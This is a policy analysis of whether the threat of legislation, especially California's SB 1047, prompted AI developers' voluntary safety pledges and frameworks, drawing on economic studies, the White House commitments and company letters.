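Acting voluntarily to forestall a law makes sense only if it makes people less keen on the law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested this directly in experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often call for environmental rules. The experiments measured how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected each group's demand for regulation.

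Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict government regulation. This is perhaps more surprising for activists and officials, who know the subject better than voters do and have more reason to suspect a company's motives. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. When some companies stay out, part of the problem remains unsolved, and supporters of a law can point to those companies.

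These results support the main assumption in the economic models, and they may help explain why AI companies have cited their own voluntary pledges when arguing against bills. But the participants were responding to the researchers' descriptions of the programmes. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the bill's supporters, who might point out that companies had broken earlier promises or could withdraw the new ones. Lower demand for a law doesn't always stop it, either. A legislator who has worked on a bill for a year may carry on even if voters have lost some interest, and a serious accident could quickly restore that interest.

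### Managers shown proposed AI rules

In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb surveyed more than 1,000 managers at American companies. They gave randomly chosen managers information about different proposed AI regulations, then asked about ethical issues and plans for using AI. Because the information was assigned at random, any systematic difference in the answers should be due to it.

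Managers who read about regulation rated safety as more important, along with privacy, discrimination and transparency. They also planned to adopt less AI, and to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training employees to use AI or buying AI software.

This is the only study here with random assignment and AI as its subject, but it is a poor guide to how frontier developers would respond to a threatened law. The managers worked at companies that use AI or might do so, and such a company can respond by buying less AI. A company whose whole business is building the most capable models can't easily cut back on AI. It could delay a release or add safeguards, but the survey did not cover either.

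The managers also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked what they did. After reading about AI regulation, they may have rated safety highly because the survey had brought it to mind, or because that seemed to be the right answer. The proposed rules were probably news to many of them, whereas a frontier developer employs people to follow every draft of a bill. The experiment measures the effect of learning about possible regulation, and a developer would have learned about it long before a vote.

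### Which findings should apply to AI developers

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that companies under threat change what they disclose more readily than they change expensive conduct. Both Hsueh's and Stanny's results show this, and nothing about it is specific to climate change. Hsueh's result on climate managers suggests that developers with established safety teams will publish first and in most detail. That would not necessarily mean they feel most threatened, since they can also do the work most cheaply.

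Spillover should also occur among AI developers, perhaps more strongly than among the companies Reid and Toffel studied, because AI developers already copy one another's frameworks. If one developer publishes a framework because of a bill, a competitor the bill would not cover may soon face questions from its own staff and customers about why it has none.

The finding that voluntary programmes work best when a whole industry joins could help or hurt AI developers. A dozen companies can agree far more easily than thousands of factories. But in such a small group everyone will notice who refuses, and one prominent developer without a framework could give legislators a reason to act against all of them.

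The effect sizes should not carry over to AI developers at all, because they are averages across hundreds of companies or thousands of plants. Among a dozen developers, Hsueh's figure of close to 10 percent would mean about one more company publishing a framework, which could easily happen by chance.

The findings on state politics are also a poor match for AI. A factory stands in one state and answers mainly to that state's government, so researchers could compare states with strong and weak campaigns, or with Republican and Democratic governors. AI developers offer the same model across the country and usually abroad. A strict law in California can therefore affect what a developer does everywhere, which may leave no unaffected group for comparison. For the same reason, a developer that faces possible rules from California, New York, the US federal government and the European Union has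 less reason to relax its precautions when one of them drops its plans. The rebound described in *The Political Carbon Cycle* may be weaker among AI developers, or may come only when several governments drop their plans at the same time.

Researchers also lack the kind of data that made the pollution studies possible. Vidovic and Khanna chose to study a programme that was already twenty years old because American law had required every sizeable plant to report its releases in a standard way. They were wary of newer programmes that relied on companies' own accounts, citing evidence that firms' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were biased in the firms' favour. For most of the period since 2023, outsiders have depended heavily on AI developers' accounts of their safety practices. They can find the exact day a company published a new safety framework, but they often can't tell whether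 the company changed how it trains or secures its models.

The dispute over the 33/50 programme was mainly about a fall in toxic releases that had begun before the programme did. Releases fell fairly steadily over several years, so economists could at least estimate what would have happened without the programme. This is harder to do for AI. Developers had published hardly any frameworks before the summer of 2023, when governments were already discussing regulation, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with.

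## The first pledges, 2023 to mid-2024

On July 21, 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden at the White House and agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments. Over the next ten months, three of the companies published safety frameworks, Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. Congress passed no AI safety law in that time, and until February 2024 no American bill would have required a company to write a framework. The early pledges therefore help show what developers did when a law was only a possibility.

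### What the companies promised the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test new models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
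4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first commitment is the most detailed. It requires companies to examine whether a model could help people make weapons or break into computers, whether it could control physical systems, and whether it could copy itself. But none of the eight commitments specifies a test result that should stop a release, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and still release the model.

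Where the first commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any yet released, which exempted GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other product then on sale. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second group, covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the earlier wording, the pledge might never have applied to a company whose models were less powerful than those of the leading companies.

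The text sets no penalties and names nobody to enforce it. DailyAI reported that Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised in a radio interview to use "every lever" the federal government had, and said legislation was needed too. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission could already treat a broken pledge as deception. The commission had brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy rules. The firm conceded that words like "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway, but thought the promises to test models and report their limits were specific enough to act on. Signing therefore carried some legal risk, which a company could reduce by keeping its promises vague.

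### The prospect of a law in 2023

Officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, told the company leaders that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation.

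Under Álvarez Ugarte's broad definition, all these statements count as threats, but mild ones. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, planned to introduce a bill, but companies could learn little from that about what the law might cost them. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the pledges might be the strongest measure available, because party politics so often blocked American AI rules. It also predicted that the European Union would soon pass a comprehensive law.

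Several of the companies were also asking for regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. On the day of the White House announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models". PBS reported that smaller competitors worried about who would gain from such rules. These requests are more consistent with wanting to supply the template for a law, or to impose costs on rivals, than with wanting to forestall a law. However, a company risks much less by endorsing the idea of a law than by endorsing a bill with penalties.

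In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a small gesture is enough to prevent a law that is unlikely to pass, and for some companies the July pledge was one. OpenAI (2023) described its progress that October in an update for a British summit on AI safety. Before signing, it had published two system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, and had brought in outsiders to check whether GPT-4 could help with weapons or hacking, or could copy itself. After signing, it tested its image generator, DALL-E 3, for diagrams that might help someone make a weapon, and described this work as within the scope of its commitments. The testers found minimal risk. Without the pledge, OpenAI might have skipped that test, but it had run similar ones on GPT-4 and might have extended them anyway.

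### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first framework on September 19, 2023, and promised far more than it had to the White House. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

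Anthropic would test for level 3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. If a model failed them before the required security was in place, Anthropic would pause training. It would not release a level 3 model until expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get meaningful help from it in causing a catastrophe. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

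These promises would be expensive to keep, but they applied to future models. The measures required at level 2 largely overlapped with the White House commitments, and the policy did not change the products Anthropic already sold.

Only Anthropic could enforce the policy directly. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company. A designated employee reported to the board each quarter. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe.

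The policy lists two influences: a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (later called METR) were developing, and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that as Anthropic's chief executive he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months. If those were the three months before publication, he started in June, after the White House had summoned him and other company heads in May but before the White House commitments.

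Amodei also said that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. A company that only wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to present its policy as a draft of one. But Anthropic had much to gain from a law based on its own policy, so these statements don't show that it was acting against its interests.

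### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that made some disclosure compulsory. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models or intending to (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. California later used the 10^26 figure in SB 53.

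Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, so he didn't need a new vote in Congress. Developers now knew that the government could impose duties on them while legislation was stalled. But the next president could cancel those duties just as easily, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

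The order also required less than Anthropic's policy did. A company had to report the results of any relevant red-teaming it had done and any steps it took in response. If it learned that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it had to tell the government, but this section of the order did not require it to fix the problem or delay the release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

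OpenAI announced on October 26, 2023 that it was writing a framework. Biden signed the order four days later, so the signing did not prompt the decision. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18. The framework covers four kinds of danger: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. The company would rate each model's risk in every category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards.

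It promised to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower, although it could continue work that made the model safer. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework included a pledge to pause, which the White House commitments did not.

The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the final decisions. An internal advisory group made recommendations, but he could act without it. The board of directors could reverse his decisions, but that power looked weaker in practice than in the written rules. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

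OpenAI described the framework as one way of meeting its July commitments to the White House. It also praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and urged the rest of the industry to do something similar. The prospect of legislation may have influenced OpenAI through the White House pledge, but Anthropic's example and the British summit probably did too.

### Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul summit

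Google DeepMind followed with a safety framework on May 17, 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. Google DeepMind (2024) set capability thresholds, which it called "Critical Capability Levels", for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

Google DeepMind's framework was the least binding of the three. The company promised so little that outsiders had hardly anything to enforce. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the document for using "aim" a lot and never "commit", and for describing several levels of security and deployment protections without tying them to test results. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and hoped to implement it fully by early 2025.

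Four days later, on May 21, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Wang and colleagues list signatories beyond the big American developers, including France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

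No government could penalise a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, but the deadline made it easy to see which signatories had not published a framework, and some missed it. The summit also made publishing a framework, which three developers had already done, an expectation for the industry. A signatory that published one after the summit could have been keeping its promise rather than responding to pending laws.

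### What the dates rule out

The timing test separates a threat from one particular bill from the general prospect of regulation.

| Date | Pledge | American bill that would have required a framework | Other events that may have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | White House commitments | None | Schumer's plans; EU talks on the AI Act |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's policy | None | White House pledges; coming British summit |
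| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI's framework | None | Biden's order; agreement on the EU's AI Act earlier that month |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | SB 1047, from February 2024 | Rivals' frameworks; coming Seoul summit |
| May 21, 2024 | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Final approval of the EU's AI Act that day |

SB 1047 can't have caused Anthropic or OpenAI to publish their frameworks, unless they expected the bill before it was introduced. It could have influenced Google DeepMind, but when the company published its framework, two of its main rivals already had one, it had recently published research on testing for dangerous capabilities, and an AI safety summit was days away.

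The EU's AI Act is a more plausible explanation for the later pledges. From December 2023, developers could expect that selling their most capable models in Europe would require them to assess and reduce serious risks from those models. Some of what they promised in May 2024 may have been early compliance. But OpenAI had announced its framework six weeks before the EU's negotiators reached agreement, while they were still arguing over how to treat such models.

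The British summit also weakens the case that companies needed the threat of legislation to act. The British government encouraged developers to adopt policies like Anthropic's, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sent it accounts of their plans. Yet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. Publicity and a deadline were apparently enough to get the companies to put their plans in writing, though companies may always take a government's request as a hint of future rules.

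### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check on the White House commitments, scoring the sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the pledge's own wording. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 77 percent, close behind OpenAI's 83 percent. Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13 percent, against an average of 53 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit with what the first group already did in its ordinary business. If so, the gap is due more to which companies signed first than to any effect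 of signing.

Companies scored best where disclosure helped them. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but those scores are harder to interpret because describing defences in detail can help attackers, and the companies had promised to report publicly only on the subjects in the sixth commitment. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

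Companies scored an average of 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these scores, because a reward that nobody knows about won't attract many reports. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes that excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so loosely worded that these schemes arguably satisfied it.

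Other scores may be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either.

The study relies on what companies disclosed. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the companies changed after signing.

### A prototype or a way to buy time?

Supporters said the pledges gave lawmakers something to work from. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, called the White House commitments a foundation for the company's work with policymakers. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises let officials see prototypes of possible rules.

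Biden's order is good evidence for this view. It named four subjects on which developers had to report their red-team results: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four have close counterparts in the July commitments, and the order's list left out only the last item in the July text, social risks such as bias. However, the White House was already working on the order in July. The companies may have agreed to an early version of the government's plans, in which case officials learned less from the pledges than the resemblance suggests.

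Critics thought the companies were getting credit for very little. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that they had adopted "the trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through. Campaigners welcomed the July pledges but immediately pressed Congress and regulators for enforceable rules (Common Dreams, 2023). They had reason to worry, since Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found in experiments that even modest voluntary programmes reduce people's support for regulation.

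But to show that the pledges delayed regulation, critics would need evidence that lawmakers held back because of them. Congress passed no AI safety legislation, but it had often failed to regulate technology companies that had made no such promises. If the pledges were meant to stop new rules, they did not work for long. Officials kept calling for legislation after July 2023, Biden issued binding rules within about three months, and a California senator introduced SB 1047 less than seven months after the first pledges.

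The companies may have gained more from what the pledges left out. The July commitments did not specify which test results should stop a release, and neither did the reporting rules in Biden's order. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published their own criteria by the end of 2023, but only as company policies that they could rewrite.

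## California's SB 1047 in 2024: what developers did while the bill was pending

On February 7, 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required AI developers to write safety frameworks. The state Senate passed it in May and the Assembly in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Companies lobbied hard over the bill and won large changes to its text. There is much less evidence that the bill changed how they handled safety.

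### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that this computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model. Like the first White House pledges, the bill therefore did not cover products that companies already sold.

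Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly every copy under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with any secrets removed, and follow it.

The protocol would have been a legally binding safety framework. It would have had to describe the developer's tests and protections, and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general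 within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A court would consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30 percent. The fines would apply only from 2026, and only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

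### How the bill changed

Wiener's early version was much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the text as it stood in March. It required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous abilities in a model. Those who said they could had to certify this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. Developers also had to follow the agency's safety guidance. Fines were a share of all development costs except labour and did not depend on harm.

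Industry groups called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. The committee replied that developers who could not rule out danger could still train their models with safeguards, and that most would probably do so.

In June the Assembly's privacy committee tightened parts of the bill. It removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as harmless themselves, required outside audits from 2028, and replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban. It also eased a requirement that had worried the open-source community, so that developers would not have to shut down copies outside their control.

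The largest concessions came in August, after Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require a protocol but let each company decide what it contained, and to hold a developer liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

| Part of the bill | What Anthropic asked for in July | Final text |
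|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, but another agency and a new board kept some powers |
| Fines on developers before any harm | Only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court orders before any harm | The same limits | Available for any violation |
| Quality of the protocol | Count it when judging reasonable care | Counted |
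| Penalty of perjury | Remove it | Removed |
| Uniform prices for computing power and models | Remove them | Removed |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove them | Kept |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |

Anthropic later described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, agreed that many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. He welcomed several but found it "rather scary" that the state could now impose serious fines only after a disaster or on the brink of one. Anthropic was not the only influence, since legislators also accepted changes that open-source developers wanted. Some provisions became stricter. The final bill brought compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026, though it dropped the June requirement that a developer obtain an auditor's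 certificate before releasing a model.

### Two records from the same months

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the dates of the main votes on the bill. The table shows the bill's progress alongside what developers did about safety and said about the bill.

| 2024 | Progress of the bill | Safety documents and practices | Letters and statements |
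|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | Introduced February 7 | | Trade associations oppose it |
| May | Senate passes it on May 21 | Google DeepMind's framework; Seoul commitments, also on May 21 | |
| July | In Assembly committees | Apple joins the White House commitments; Magic has a framework by July 23 | Anthropic offers support if legislators amend the bill |
| August | Amended; Assembly passes it on August 28 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to federal testing | OpenAI opposes it; Anthropic cautiously favours it; Elon Musk supports it |
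| September | Vetoed September 29 | | Both sides lobby the governor |

The agreements on federal testing look more like a response to the bill than any other safety measure in the table. On August 29, a day after the Assembly vote, the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. This suited OpenAI, which was arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. But Anthropic made the same kind of agreement while telling the governor that the bill was probably worth having, so a wish to stop the bill can't fully explain the agreements.

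### Where the companies stood

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. It asked for federal rules instead and endorsed three bills in Congress that would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widened access to research computing and improved AI education. None of the three would have required developers to write a safety protocol. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had urged the Senate to require licenses for the most capable models.

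Google and Meta opposed the bill too. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the bill's opponents predicted it would damage innovation because it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company positions, Google warned of fragmented state oversight, and Meta considered the required risk assessments too broad.

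Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, backed the bill but described this as a "tough call" (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. Yet xAI had not published a framework of its own by the time of the veto, and neither had Meta. Whether a company supported or opposed the bill was evidently a poor guide to whether it already did what the bill would have required.

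Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, pointed out that three of the largest AI developers had fought the bill. Its $100 million threshold also exempted most smaller companies. Both facts count against some critics' suspicion that the largest developers secretly wanted the bill because it would burden smaller rivals. A developer with a strong safety protocol could still have gained from a law that made its large rivals match it.

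### Both sides cited the voluntary pledges

In its letter, OpenAI cited the White House commitments as part of the federal effort on AI safety and wrote that they had "reinforced our existing practices". It did not mention its own Preparedness Framework. If the company had published that framework mainly to forestall legislation, the letter would have been an obvious place to cite it.

After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce noted in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* that many of its members supported the White House commitments and others like them. It offered to back similar voluntary commitments in 2025, through an executive order or a bill.

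Supporters of SB 1047 cited the same pledges as a reason to pass it. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Wiener called the bill "light-touch" for the same reason. Having publicly promised to test their models, companies would find it hard to argue that a testing requirement would ruin them.

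The economic models of forestalling mostly assume that voluntary action makes a law less likely. In this case it also made a law look easy to comply with. The pledges had not removed public demand for a law either. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Many respondents had probably never heard of the pledges, so the poll doesn't contradict the experiments in which voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation. But it suggests that the pledges had limited political value outside the legislature.

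### Anthropic's letter to the governor

On August 21, after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counted this as support, while Brice wrote that the company had declined to take a side. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that followed, Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

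According to the letter, in August 2024 some companies still had no safety and security protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or test results. The last claim was somewhat too strong, since Kelley Drye had argued that the Federal Trade Commission could already treat a broken safety pledge as deception. But the commission would have had to establish that in a case, while SB 1047 would have banned such statements outright.

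Elsewhere Anthropic predicted that the bill, if it became law, would give companies a reason to write protocols that worked, because their liability after a disaster would depend partly on the quality of those protocols. They would also have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk rather than only in more capable models. This is plausible, particularly because courts would have compared each protocol with those of rival developers. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its July letter that companies that did not believe in catastrophic risks could choose not to guard against them, at their own peril.

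Anthropic's predictions are not evidence that the pending bill improved any developer's safety protocol. Anthropic gave no example of a company that had written or strengthened one because of the bill. If anything, its description of the industry suggests that the threat of legislation had little effect, since some developers still had no protocol after the bill had been before the legislature for six months and had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1.

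Anthropic did not name those developers. It had an interest in stressing its rivals' failings, because the law would have applied to them too. It expected little disruption to its own work. In its July letter, the company called its existing policy, which it had already applied to two major product launches, a reasonable burden for any company able to train a model the bill would cover.

### The veto

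In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that its requirements did not depend on whether a company used a model in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

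Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill give little evidence that the companies' voluntary restraint helped to defeat it. He did not mention their pledges or frameworks, or argue that companies could be left to regulate themselves. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, adding that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He did cite the AI Safety Institute's work on guidance about national security risks, but that is closer to OpenAI's case for federal leadership than to a case for self-regulation.

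Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's executive order did bind them, but only to report. Kohler and Klaus (2024) noted in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers already had a general duty under negligence law to take reasonable care. They thought the bill would have clarified that duty and let the state act against companies that refused to test their models.

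In the spring, a coalition of industry associations told the Senate committee that the bill failed to address risks from small but malicious models. Astral Codex Ten rejected the point about small models, but it went too far in doubting that anyone actually opposed the bill for regulating too little. Still, the coalition was not asking legislators to extend the bill to those models, and Newsom did not propose a way to do so. The blog suspected that wealthy investors close to the governor had swayed him, but its account drew on anonymous supporters of the bill and offered no direct evidence of his motives.

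### Did the threat change the companies or the bill?

By the timing test, the bill could have influenced only a few company actions: the frameworks from Google DeepMind and Magic, the Seoul commitments, Apple's pledge and the federal testing agreements. The bill is a poor explanation for the Seoul commitments, even though the state Senate voted on it the same day, because the Asian and European signatories had much less to fear from a California law than the American developers.

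The threat was greatest in September, when the bill needed only Governor Newsom's signature. A developer without a safety framework that hoped to forestall the bill through better safety practices would have had the most reason to publish one then. Meta, which would have had to write a protocol under the law, lobbied against the bill but did not publish a framework. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this response when a bill might well fail and satisfying its supporters would take a large concession. Companies had reason to hope for a veto, since Newsom had warned at a Berkeley summit in May that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI.

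Early compliance was not urgent either. No existing model was large enough for the bill to cover, and the fines and audits would not have begun until 2026. A developer could wait for the governor's decision and still have 15 months to prepare for them.

The companies' frameworks show little sign of the bill's influence. Google DeepMind's framework did not use the bill's figure of $500 million in damage. The bill's protocols broadly resemble the frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the bill was introduced.

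There is much stronger public evidence that the threat of legislation led companies to change the bill than that it led them to change their own conduct. In July, Anthropic asked that the quality of a company's protocol be a factor in deciding whether the company had exercised reasonable care. By the end of August, the bill listed that factor first. Legislators also met Anthropic's demands on perjury, pricing and the Frontier Model Division within weeks.

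Comparing changes to the bill with changes at companies is somewhat unfair, because only legislatures publish their drafts. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June and August. A developer could have started work on shutdown controls or prepared for audits that summer without telling anyone.

The amendments would have eased the law for every large developer, including those that had done nothing to improve it, but they won over few opponents. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the Assembly had substantially amended the bill but still found serious problems with its basic design. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition two days later. Neither OpenAI in that letter nor Anthropic in its two letters offered a new safety commitment in return for changing or dropping the bill.

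## After the veto: new frameworks and looser promises, October 2024 to mid-2025

Seven companies published their first safety frameworks in the six months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, even though the federal government cancelled its reporting rules for AI developers in the same period. Over the following year, several developers made their promises vaguer or easier to set aside. This period provides the best available reversal test, because if the threat of American legislation had kept those promises in place, they should have weakened once the threat faded.

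### How far the threat fell

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 orders and memoranda, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance".

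Developers no longer had to send the government the reports that Biden's order had required. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this reduced outside constraint on them while competition was already eroding their voluntary promises. But removing these reporting requirements made little direct difference to what a company could build or sell. It mattered more as a sign that new federal rules were unlikely.

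Other governments were still planning rules. In California, Senator Wiener had already introduced SB 53. Developers of general-purpose models were due to take on duties under European Union law in August 2025. A company selling models in both the United States and Europe had less to fear from American lawmakers than in September 2024, but was closer to having to comply with European law.

### Seven frameworks around the Paris summit

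In August 2024, METR counted only three detailed policies among the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported in September that another 13 companies intended to publish theirs by February 2025. These companies had announced their plans while SB 1047 was pending, and most went ahead after the veto.

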